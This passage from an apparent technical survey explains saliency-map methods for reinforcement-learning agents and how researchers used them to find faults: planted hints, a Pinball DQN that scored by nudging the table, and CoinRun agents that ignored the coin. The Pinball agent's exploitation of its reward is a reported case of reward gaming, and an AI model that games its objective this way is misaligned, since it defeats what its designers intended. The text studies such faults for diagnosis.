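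The gate learned from artificially corrupted images with known labels. In simulation, it missed 3.1% of corrupted steps when training had included that kind of corruption and 24% when it had not. It closed wrongly on at most 0.4% of clean steps. Wang and colleagues caution that the uncertainty is not a calibrated probability of error. They also limited the corruption tests to ordinary ground and stairs, because a robot can't judge the width of a gap without vision, so walking blind is not a safe fallback if the camera fails just before a jump.

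## Saliency maps and the agent that read a planted hint

Gates and ensembles can both miss a wrong cue that every network has learned, such as the toy car's roadside marker. An engineer can look for this kind of fault with a saliency map, which scores the inputs behind a single decision. The scores usually appear as a coloured layer over the game screen. Different methods of computing them can produce quite different pictures of the same decision.

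### The gradient of a Q-value

The simplest map uses the gradient. For an input s_i, such as the brightness of one pixel, the score is

∂Q(s, a) / ∂s_i

This is the rate at which the Q-value of action a changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. A program computes the rates for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network, similar to the pass used to adjust the weights in training. Near the current state, the network behaves like a linear function with these rates as its coefficients.

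For the toy car, the gradient of the value of driving is (2, 1), so the value rises by 2 for each unit of distance and by 1 for each unit on the marker. The engineer can see the fault from the second number before the car has driven anywhere. In a deep network, these rates change from state to state, so the engineer gets a separate map for every frame.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew maps like this for a Q-network playing a racing game. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, did the same for DQNs on three Atari games and noticed that the networks' estimates depended partly on the pixels of the score display.

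A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the car's network counted the marker up to a reading of 0.2 and ignored anything above that. At m = 0.5 the marker's gradient would be 0, although the marker would still be adding 0.2 to the value of driving. Gradient maps of game screens also tend to be speckled and hard to read. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) found them so noisy that they were of little use for debugging.

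Two variants give cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass so that every negative gradient becomes 0 at each ReLU. Grad-CAM works with the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of a convolutional layer, which are small images showing where the layer has detected some pattern. It weights each feature map by its average gradient and keeps the positive part of the sum:

α_k = average over positions of ∂Q(s, a) / ∂A_k
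map = max(0, Σ α_k · A_k)

The result is only as detailed as the layer, so the program has to enlarge it to fit the screen.

### Blurring a region or removing an object

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measured what happens when part of the picture loses its detail. Their method blurs the frame I around one pixel:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + blur(I) ⊙ M

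M is a soft spot that is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 around it. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain. Covering it with a grey square would also remove it, but the square has edges and a colour of its own, and the network might respond to those. The score for the chosen pixel is

½ · ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π is the list of raw scores that the network gives to the actions before it converts them to probabilities. A second map uses the network's estimate V of the state's value, with the score ½ · (V(I) − V(I′))². To save time, Greydanus and colleagues blurred only every fifth pixel in each direction, which for an 80-by-80 frame still means 256 blurred copies.

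They used A3C agents, but with a Q-network, the list of Q-values can take the place of π. Setting the toy car's marker to 0 lowers the Q-value of driving from 0.7 to 0.5. Braking is worth 0.6, so the car now brakes. This is direct evidence that the marker determined the car's action, but the marker's score is only ½ · 0.2² = 0.02. Setting the distance to 0 lowers the Q-value of driving to −0.3 and scores 0.5. Because the formula squares the changes, the marker appears 25 times fainter than the distance, and a viewer could easily miss it.

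Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed whole objects. Their program finds the objects by sliding a small sample picture of each kind across the screen, then paints one of them over with the background colour to get a new state s_o. The object's score is

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

This keeps the sign. A positive w means the object raises the action's value, as a pellet might in Ms. Pacman, and a negative w means it lowers the value, as a ghost might. The toy car's marker scores +0.2. The thesis *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Sundar, 2018) subtracts in the opposite order, so objects that support an action appear dark.

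All these methods depend on which value counts as blank. If the program replaced the marker with its usual reading, and that reading happened to be 0.2, the marker would score 0 even though its weight is wrong. A distance reading of 0 means that the car is touching whatever lies ahead, not that nothing is there. Removing inputs one at a time can also hide a cue. If two identical markers stood beside the road and the network used the higher reading, removing either one would change nothing.

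### Dividing up the Q-value

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the Q-value itself and divides it among the inputs. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, set out how this works for a DQN. The output for the chosen action receives a relevance equal to its Q-value, and the other outputs receive none. Each unit k then passes its relevance R_k back to the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each of them contributed:

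R_j = Σ_k [ (a_j · w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (a_i · w_ik)⁺ ] · R_k

Here a_j is the output of unit j, w_jk is the weight from unit j to unit k, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with 0. Each unit passes on all the relevance it receives, so the relevances in each layer add up to the Q-value.

For the toy car, the distance contributes 1.0 to driving and the marker contributes 0.2. The rule leaves out the constant −0.5, so the distance gets 1.0/1.2 of the 0.7, or 0.58, and the marker gets the remaining 0.12.

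In Ms. Pacman this rule highlighted almost every object on the screen. To make the map more selective, Huber and colleagues changed the rule between convolutional layers so that all of a unit's relevance went to the single unit that contributed most to it. Their maps then concentrated on the area around Pacman. The toy car has no convolutional layers, but this selective rule would still assign the whole 0.7 to the distance and nothing to the marker. A selective map is easier to read, but it can leave out a wrong cue that is not the largest influence.

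The table compares the methods on the car at d = 0.5 and m = 0.2, with 0 as the blank value. It includes SARFA (explained below), a score based on action probabilities.

| Method | Distance | Marker | Marker as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Removal | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Squared change | 0.5 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Relevance propagation | 0.58 | 0.12 | 20% |
| SARFA | 0.38 | 0.10 | 25% |

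Someone who reads the numbers can find the marker in every row. In a picture, the difference between 50% and 4% could determine whether anyone notices it.

### One action, a gap between two, or the state's value

A map also depends on which number it explains. At d = 0.4 and m = 0.1, driving is worth 0.4 and braking 0.6, so the car brakes. Gradient maps of the chosen action's Q-value and of the state's value (the highest Q-value available) are both blank, because braking is worth 0.6 whatever the inputs are. But the gap Q(drive) − Q(brake) has the gradient (2, 1), which shows that the marker can still affect the choice. A marker reading above 0.3 would make the car drive.

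A map of a single Q-value can also highlight an input that has no effect on whether the car drives or brakes. Suppose the car had a battery gauge that added the same amount to both Q-values, because a full battery allows more trips later. The gauge would show up on a map of either Q-value but score 0 on a map of the gap between them.

Wang and colleagues built a Q-network in which an engineer can examine the two kinds of influence separately. Their dueling network has one stream that estimates the state's value V and another that estimates each action's advantage A, and it combines them as

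Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′

They drew gradient maps of both streams for two moments in the racing game Enduro. The value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly empty when no car was close, and lit up when there was one directly in front. An engineer who wants to know what makes the agent steer should look at the advantage map, because in a map of the combined Q-value, the horizon and the score might draw attention away from the car ahead.

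In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in chess. In one position, the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it makes nearly every white move worse, so the methods of Greydanus and Iyer both mark it as important. The policy map of Greydanus and colleagues makes a different error by marking a black pawn. Removing the pawn improves another bishop move without changing the value of the chosen one, but the map responds to changes in any action.

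Their alternative, SARFA, tries to isolate the effect on the chosen action â. It first converts the Q-values into probabilities:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The drop Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â) measures how much the disturbance from s to s′ hurts â compared with the other actions. If every Q-value falls by the same amount, Δp is 0, which takes care of the white queen. SARFA then leaves â out, computes probabilities for the remaining actions before and after the disturbance, and measures how much they have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

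K = 1 / (1 + D)
S = 2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

A large shift among the other actions makes K small and lowers the score, which is meant to handle the pawn example. For the toy car, removing the marker lowers the probability of driving from 0.525 to 0.475. The car has only one other action, so no such shift is possible, K = 1, and S is about 0.10.

SARFA's correction for other actions is fairly weak when Δp is small. Suppose there are two other actions, and their probabilities shift from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. Then D is 0.37 and K is 0.73, but with Δp = 0.05 the correction only lowers the score from 0.095 to 0.094. SARFA also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the car's Q-values were ten times as large, it would make the same choices, but the marker's score would rise from 0.10 to 0.63.

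Puri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their program can't score an empty square, even though a chess move often depends on an open line. Removing pieces can also produce positions that could never occur. They tested SARFA on Stockfish, on a Go agent and on the A3C agents from Greydanus and colleagues. None of these is a DQN, although SARFA's formulas need only Q-values.

### A hint hidden in the frame

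A saliency map of an ordinary agent is hard to check because nobody knows for certain what the agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a fault. They used a strong agent as the expert and added hint pixels to the top of every frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The brightness of these pixels showed which action the expert was most likely to take. A new agent then learned to predict the expert's choices from the altered frames, which it could do by following the game or, much more easily, by reading the hint pixels.

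The control agents were trained in the same way, except that their hint pixels were random and so carried no information. All the agents used the same actor-critic network as the paper's A3C agents, not a Q-network, and they learned by imitation instead of from reward.

After three million frames, every agent scored at or above the human level. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the hinted agents from the controls by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed the difference in all three games. Blurring the hint pixels strongly changed the hinted agents' action scores, while the control agents' maps highlighted parts of the game.

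This is good evidence that a map can expose a wrong cue when the score and the behavior look fine. But the case is about as easy as one could design, because the hint sat outside the playing area, where no game object ever appears, and gave away the whole answer. The wrong cue in Pong, the opponent's paddle, is much harder to spot on a map. The toy car's marker is more like the planted hint, but only for an engineer who already knows that the marker is irrelevant.

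Greydanus and colleagues don't report what happened when the hint was wrong or missing, so the experiment didn't measure the harm the map would have prevented. A map of a hinted agent also can't show whether the agent could still play without the hint. Answering such questions requires changing the game, which is partly why Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, regard saliency maps as a source of hypotheses rather than explanations.

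### A submarine that stays at one depth

Rosynski and colleagues used saliency maps to recognise memorised behavior that nobody had planted. They trained Q-networks and A3C agents on Breakout and Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots fish, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Two of their Seaquest agents, one a dueling double DQN, earned a high reward by staying at a fixed depth and shooting left or right whenever something appeared at that depth.

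The guided-backpropagation map for the DQN showed strong gradients around a fish at the submarine's depth and almost none around two fish elsewhere. Rosynski and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorized its routine and ignored the rest of the sea. They expected it to cope badly if the fish began to swim diagonally, and thought a lower-scoring agent that pursued the fish might do better. The map of the value stream also highlighted the oxygen bar, so the network had learned that low oxygen means the episode will soon end, even though the agent had never learned to surface.

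The diagnosis is plausible, but the map alone doesn't prove it. A fish at another depth may not matter to the decision to shoot now, so a competent agent might also give it little weight. Anyone watching the game could see that the submarine never changed depth. Rosynski and colleagues didn't test their prediction that the agent would fail if the fish moved differently. Earlier research on image classifiers had also found that guided backpropagation partly reproduces the outlines in a picture regardless of what the network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues dispute that this applies to game-playing agents, but they rely mostly on comparing pictures by eye.

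Their more convincing result is that saliency maps helped them find programming errors. One of their Q-networks was earning 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as much as a similar network without the errors. When they drew separate maps for its two streams, the gradients in the advantage stream looked normal, but those in the value stream were strong and chaotic. This led them to two mistakes in the code: one layer was connected wrongly, and the program merged the streams incorrectly. The map pointed to a particular part of the network, and they could confirm the fault by reading the code. In a failed A3C agent, the maps showed that only the first three layers were learning, and replacing the later layers fixed the problem.

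The maps were less useful for explaining individual actions. Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to highlight the fish that the submarine was about to avoid or attack, but found no sign of this. Huber and colleagues also found that their relevance propagation maps hardly depended on the network's last layers, where the values of the different actions separate. Such a map can show that a network has detected a fish without showing why the agent turned left.

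### Can people find the fault?

Engineers know how a saliency map was made and may have hundreds to compare. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, classify these maps as a tool for developers and experts. However, most of the experiments with people have tested students or the general public.

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of two Breakout agents, one that used the planted hint and one control, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. The number who correctly chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18, and the number who chose the hinted agent fell from 15 to 8. Five couldn't tell either time. With the maps, 21 of the 31 identified the hint pixels as the hinted agent's main source of information.

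The maps helped, but 13 students still chose wrongly or couldn't decide, even though this fault was easy to see. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice, and some students might have changed their minds on a second viewing even without the maps.

Predicting what an agent will do next is harder. Iyer and colleagues tested 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh on Ms. Pacman, and Sundar reports the full results. In one task, participants watched a short clip and judged whether a set of object maps came from it. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other, they watched a clip that stopped just before an important move, saw either three screenshots or three maps, and predicted the move. The group with maps was right 58.0% of the time, about the same as the 56.5% for the group with screenshots.

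The results varied between clips. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pacman to turn left for a cherry, as a person would, while 60% of the map group expected Pacman to carry on down towards some pellets. The map group did better on that clip, but the screenshot group did better on another. The maps may therefore help most when an agent does something a person wouldn't, which is often when an engineer needs help, but ten clips are too few to establish this.

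#### Adding maps to a summary of behavior

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) published a larger test with DQNs. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards: one with the normal game reward, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They recruited 133 participants online, and each participant watched a summary of five short clips for each agent.

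The program picked clips at random for half the participants. For the rest, it chose clips of important states, meaning those with a large gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values, and skipped any state too similar to one it had already chosen. A large gap means that the second-best action has a much lower estimated return than the best one. Half of each group also saw saliency maps over the video.

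Participants chose the better player from each pair of agents and named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. The table gives the share of correct choices in the first task and the average score in the second, where higher is better.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Better agent chosen | Score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random | yes | 65% | 0.73 |
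| Important states | no | 70% | 2.5 |
| Important states | yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Choosing the clips well significantly improved both results when there were no maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve any result. The rise from 54% to 65% came close to significance (p = 0.062), as did the improvement in participants' written descriptions of the agents' strategies when the clips showed important states (p = 0.088).

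When people watched random clips, adding saliency maps halved their score for naming objects. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps improved the score and got a p-value of 0.965. Testing for a decrease instead would give roughly 0.04, so the maps may have misled people who saw random clips. But nobody planned that comparison, and one such result among many could be due to chance.

Participants' comments suggest some reasons for the weak effect. Fewer than one in three of their justifications mentioned the maps, and one person found the green highlighting too small to follow in a moving video. In a pilot study, some people took widely spread highlights as a sign of a good agent that considered everything, when the agent had not yet learned what was important. Among the 19 participants who had studied AI or done research in it, those who had maps did somewhat better at choosing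 agents, but each group had only four or five of these participants, too few to establish whether experts benefit.

#### When a map helps and when it misleads

The clearest benefit of saliency maps in a study with people comes from chess. Puri and colleagues gave fifteen puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map, taking 78 seconds on average, and 72.4% with a SARFA map, taking 67 seconds. They solved 40.8% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.6% with maps made by the method of Iyer and colleagues. By these figures, the Iyer maps were much worse than no map, although Puri and colleagues describe them as slightly better.

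The maps explained moves by Stockfish, which plays these puzzles far better than the participants, so a good map worked as a hint towards the right answer. Someone looking for a fault cannot assume the agent's move is right, and a clear map could make a bad move look reasonable. Still, the study shows that a map can help or do harm depending on the formula used to make it.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2020 study that compared object maps with reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into parts for the different kinds of reward. Participants saw one of these, both, or only the effect of each action on the state and score. According to Huber and colleagues, people understood the agent significantly better with reward decomposition, with or without maps, while the effect of maps alone was weaker and could have been chance (p = 0.086). Unlike a coloured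 patch on the screen, a breakdown of the expected reward shows what the agent stands to gain or lose.

#### Showing the risk itself

*xSRL*, by Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), takes this further and uses no saliency maps. It explains a trained agent with two extra networks. One estimates Q_task, the reward the agent will collect, and the other estimates Q_risk, a Q-value for danger much like the one SEVI's safety critic learns. The system groups similar states and draws the groups as a graph, with the agent's actions as arrows and both values written beside each group. The tested agents were soft actor-critic agents, not DQNs, and had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

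Shefin and colleagues divided 270 participants into nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of three explanations: the two values at the riskiest moments, the graph without the values, or both together. Each group also saw one of three ways of making the agent safer. Participants watched the agent succeed, then fail when an attacker interfered with its actions, then succeed under attack with the safety measure in place. They answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

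For the unprotected agent under attack, people who saw only the values answered 48.1% of questions correctly, while the graph group and the full-version group each answered 60.4% correctly. For the protected agents, the figures were 68.9% with the values, 73.7% with the graph and 77.4% with the full version. When people had to pick the safer of two agents, an average of 70% chose correctly with the values alone, 84% with the graph and 81% with the full version. As in the Pacman study, seeing the whole course of an agent's behavior helped people most. Adding the risk values to the graph made little difference.

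All of these groups received an explanation, so the study can't show how much people would have understood from the videos alone. The participants had also watched the unprotected agent fail before they answered, and Shefin and colleagues suggest that seeing how each run ended influenced people's choice of the safer agent. The graph is only an approximation, predicting 63% of the agent's actions in normal conditions and 43% under attack.

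The risk values were more useful when a program acted on them directly. Shefin and colleagues searched the graph for states with a high Q_risk and forced the agent to take bad actions in half of them, which reduced its safety by about 72%. They then added a gate that switched to a separate safety policy when Q_risk was high, and safety improved markedly without retraining the agent. An engineer can use this kind of search to find where a mistake would do the most harm, but it doesn't show that the agent would make the mistake on its own, because an attacker chose the bad actions in the test.

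## Faults found in trained agents: Pinball, CoinRun and the moments before a lost life

Greydanus and colleagues knew which pixels held the hint they had planted, so they could easily check whether a saliency map highlighted them. When an agent develops a fault by itself, the engineer has to recognise it without knowing where to look, and then show that it is real. Researchers have tried this with Q-networks, actor-critic agents and learned reward functions.

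### A pinball player that never used its flippers

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a DQN that outscored people at Atari Video Pinball. It used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the Q-value of the chosen action among the pixels. After long training, the resulting maps highlighted a few high-scoring parts of the table but not the flippers, the levers that stop the ball from falling out at the bottom.

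The researchers then watched the games these maps came from and found that the agent steered the ball entirely by nudging the table. The game declares a tilt and penalises the player for nudging too much, but the agent had learned to stay within the limit. It first sent the ball through a pipe at the top right four times, which earned an extra ball. Meanwhile, the maps highlighted the icons at the bottom of the screen that change with each pass. After the fourth pass, the maps highlighted a pipe at the top left instead, and the agent nudged the ball through that one indefinitely, scoring every time.

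None of this showed in the score, because a point counts the same however the agent earns it. A real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong shoves, and Lapuschkin and colleagues note that an update to the game's nudging limit could ruin the agent's play too. This is closer to a specification problem than to a misleading cue. As in the boat race, the agent's values are correct for the reward it was given, and people object only because they intended a different way of playing.

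The agent was already nudging in every game before anyone made the map, but no one understood the behavior until afterwards. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that watching one game with maps makes the agent's neglect of the flippers obvious, while someone without maps would have to watch many more games. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

The researchers found another fault in a Breakout DQN. Late in one game, the agent missed the ball with its paddle half hidden at the right edge of the screen, and it kept choosing to move right. The paddle could go no further, so the picture stayed the same, and the network kept computing the same Q-values and choosing the same action. In ordinary play, the agent took a random action 10% of the time, which eventually launched a new ball. The freeze appeared only when the researchers switched off the random actions, as an engineer normally would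 after training. The saliency maps showed relevance on the paddle falling to almost nothing once the ball was lost, but the freeze was obvious from watching the game.

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so the same paper introduces SpRAy, a program that shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones for a person to check. The clearest results are for image classifiers. For a Fisher vector model, which is not a neural network, SpRAy isolated groups of horse photographs that the model recognised by a source tag in the corner. When the tag was pasted onto a picture of a car, the model classified the picture as a horse. SpRAy also found that a neural network relied on the padding around aeroplane pictures, a problem people had missed when they inspected the maps by hand.

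### A suspicious map and a reassuring one

Greydanus and colleagues also found what looked like a fault they hadn't planted. Their A3C agent won over 95% of its Pong games, often with a shot the computer-controlled opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, which they couldn't have learned by watching it win.

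The saliency maps of a Pong DQN in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) looked as normal as those of the PPO agents that Blüml and colleagues describe. The DQN had the same fault, but the researchers found it only when they hid the opponent and the agent could no longer return the ball.

### What raises and lowers a CoinRun agent's hopes

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, the platform game in which Kenton and colleagues tested their ensembles. The agent receives one small image at a time and has no memory. It is rewarded only for reaching the coin, so its value estimate is roughly the probability that it will finish the level.

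They explained this estimate using a hidden layer instead of single pixels. They reduced the layer to a handful of features with a method that finds recurring combinations of signals. Many of these features detected one kind of object, such as coins, spinning saws or enemies moving left. They then used integrated gradients to divide the estimate among the features. This method averages the gradient as the layer's signals rise from zero to their actual levels, then multiplies the average by those levels.

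Averaging avoids a weakness of the plain gradient. If the marker affects the toy car's network only up to m = 0.2, the gradient at m = 0.5 is 0, even though the marker adds 0.2 to the value of driving. Between m = 0 and m = 0.5, the gradient is 1 for the first 40% of the distance and 0 for the rest. The average is therefore 0.4, which gives the marker its correct share of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The trained agent failed on about 1 level in 200, and Hilton and colleagues could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy hid a saw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far to the right and hit the saw when it reappeared. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, stepped off a box and landed on an enemy. These examples are hand-picked, and the explanations came after the failures.

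With a different search, Hilton and colleagues found errors that had not yet done any harm. They looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had predicted. At one moment, the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. At another, it misidentified the agent's crouching figure as a saw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted a single time step, too short to affect what the agent did.

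### Blinding the agent to test the explanation

If a feature really is how the agent detects saws, deleting it should make the agent run into saws and leave its other skills intact. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the hidden layer's signals a. Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights so that the network ignored everything along that direction, which amounts to replacing a with

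a − (a·v / v·v) · v

They made one agent blind to saws and another to enemies moving left, and tested each on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure. For comparison, the last row shows the results when they left the network unchanged and made the saws invisible.

| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
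| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited: saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited: enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw feature made collisions with saws about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. Removing the feature for enemies moving left also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because the agent failed to detect enemies moving left and hit them after they turned round. The saw result is much stronger evidence for the feature's label than a convincing picture, because if the label were wrong, removing the feature would have increased some other kind of failure, or none.

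The last row shows that the explanation was incomplete. An agent that couldn't detect saws at all would fail on about 32% of levels, so the edit made the agent only about 39% blind to them. Hilton and colleagues reached about 50% with repeated edits before the edits began to damage other skills. The network must have another way of detecting saws that doesn't appear on their maps. An engineer who checks every feature on such a map and finds nothing wrong could therefore still miss a fault. The edits only made the agent worse, and Hilton and colleagues leave open whether editing can repair an agent.

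How well the method works also depends on how the agent was trained. Hilton and colleagues trained further agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. With 100 training levels, they found about 20% of the features interpretable on average, and the maps often highlighted irrelevant background objects. With 100,000 levels, the figure was about 84%. The agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones, so an unreadable map may be a sign that an agent will do poorly on new levels despite a high training score. The ratings were subjective, though, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Hilton and colleagues call their general hypothesis, that diverse training produces interpretable features, "highly unproven".

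### The coin that the agent ignored

This analysis missed the agent's largest fault. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin on 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%, and better dodging could explain the difference.

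jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, ran the same test on the model that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it ignored the coin too. Yet the maps of that model had shown the coin raising the value estimate.

The maps may still have been accurate. Hilton and colleagues had described how attribution becomes ambiguous when two objects always appear together. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall there, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right total on every training level. A map shows whichever split the network has learned, but not what the agent will do when the coin and the wall are in different places.

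The maps also explained the value estimate, which an actor-critic agent doesn't use to choose its actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts of their agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. The part that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the value estimate depended on location. A Q-network does choose its actions from the values that the maps explain, but it could still confuse the coin with the wall.

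When jbkjr and Langosco drew maps for the changed levels, the coin had mostly lost its positive score. The value estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. In a comment on their post, Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He added that the test used a slightly different version of the game from the one his model had trained on, which may explain part of the change in the maps.

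Someone noticed the fault only after moving the coin and watching the agent run past it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

### Where people look just before a life is lost

A saliency map is easier to judge against a reference. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used the gaze of expert players. An agent reaches many bad positions that experts never get into, so the researchers trained a network on eye-tracking records to predict where an expert would look in any frame. They then drew blur maps of PPO agents with the method of Greydanus and colleagues. In their paper, an agent "attends to" an object if blurring it strongly changes the output of the agent's network.

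They scored each pair of maps in two ways. One is the ordinary correlation, while the other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which mainly penalises an agent for neglecting what the human looks at:

KL = Σ Q · log(Q / P)

Here Q is the share of human gaze on each pixel and P is the share of the agent's attention. Suppose a person's gaze is split evenly between the ball and the paddle. An agent that divides its attention equally among the ball, the paddle and the score display gets a KL of 0.41. An agent that puts 98% of its attention on the paddle and 2% on the ball gets 1.27.

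For each of five games, Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life and compared them with 100 ordinary frames. In Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, the agent's map was less like the human map just before a lost life. In one frame from Montezuma's Revenge, the agent attended to the foot of a ladder instead of its own character and a nearby enemy. In Frostbite, it attended to the entrance of an igloo while an enemy approached from the left. Guo and colleagues call these errors bad perception.

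In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more alike before a loss than at other times. One Pac-Man agent attended to the ghost that was about to catch it but ran into it anyway. In Seaquest, the agent attended to its empty oxygen bar but had failed to surface in time. Guo and colleagues attribute these losses to bad policy. In one Breakout frame, the agent ignored the ball, and in another it attended to the ball but missed it when it could have saved it.

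#### Why the map can't show a bad choice

A saliency map doesn't show whether an input's influence leads to the right action. Suppose one version of the toy car has learned the correct rule, Q(drive) = 2d − 0.5, and another has learned the reverse, Q(drive) = 1.5 − 2d. At d = 0.5, both value driving at 0.5. Setting the distance to 0 changes that value by 1 in both cars, so the squared-change score is 0.5 for both and their maps are identical. At d = 0.2, the first car brakes, but the second values driving at 1.1 and drives into the obstacle.

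A map that keeps the sign would expose the reversed rule, but it would miss the fault in a car with Q(drive) = 2d + 0.5. The gradient is 2, the same as the correct car's, yet this car still drives at d = 0.2 because Q(drive) is 0.9, which is more than 0.6. The error is in the constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. To find it, an engineer has to know which action is right or try the other actions in the game.

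Even for bad perception, a difference from human gaze suggests a fault but doesn't prove one. People keep track of some objects through memory or peripheral vision. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a driving game in which the player's own car matters to the decision but lies outside the peak of the gaze. Guo and colleagues didn't alter the frames to check whether neglecting the enemy caused the loss, though they recommend such tests. The mistake may also come before the last frame. A Pac-Man agent that attends to the ghost at the end may have gone wrong several moves earlier, when it entered the corridor.

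The researchers chose these frames because the agent lost a life, so they diagnosed the faults only afterwards. In one experiment, they looked ahead by using late-game frames from human experts' play, which the agents had never reached. In Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' saliency maps matched human gaze less closely on these frames, apparently because new objects had appeared. In one frame from Montezuma's Revenge, the agent attended to a ladder instead of an unfamiliar enemy on the left. This could have shown an engineer what the agent was likely to overlook before it got that far, although nobody checked whether it then lost a life there. The comparisons of failures and unfamiliar frames covered only PPO agents, not Q-networks.

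### Checking a reward function before any agent uses it

Saliency maps could help even before the agent exists. When engineers can't write what they want as a formula, they may train a network to predict reward from human behavior or preferences, then train an agent on its predictions. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied saliency maps to such networks. They trained the networks on the known rewards of simple environments so that they had a right answer to compare with.

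In one small grid, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal that was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. Computing this reward correctly requires finding the goal in the frame before the move and checking whether the agent covers it in the frame after. The gradient map showed that the network depended almost entirely on the frame after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if none was, since the agent hides the goal when it reaches it.

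They tested the guess with handmade frames. With no goal in the picture, the network gave a reward of nearly 1. With two goals, it gave nearly 0 even when the agent had reached one of them, and with many goals it gave a large negative reward. These results confirmed, before any agent had trained on the reward, that the network had learned the wrong rule suggested by the map.

Michaud and colleagues trained PPO agents on a clearly wrong learned reward in a grid with two goals. These agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly lower everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. The fault would become serious if, for example, some object removed every goal from the grid, because an agent would then earn reward by going to that object. Michaud and colleagues describe this case but didn't build it.

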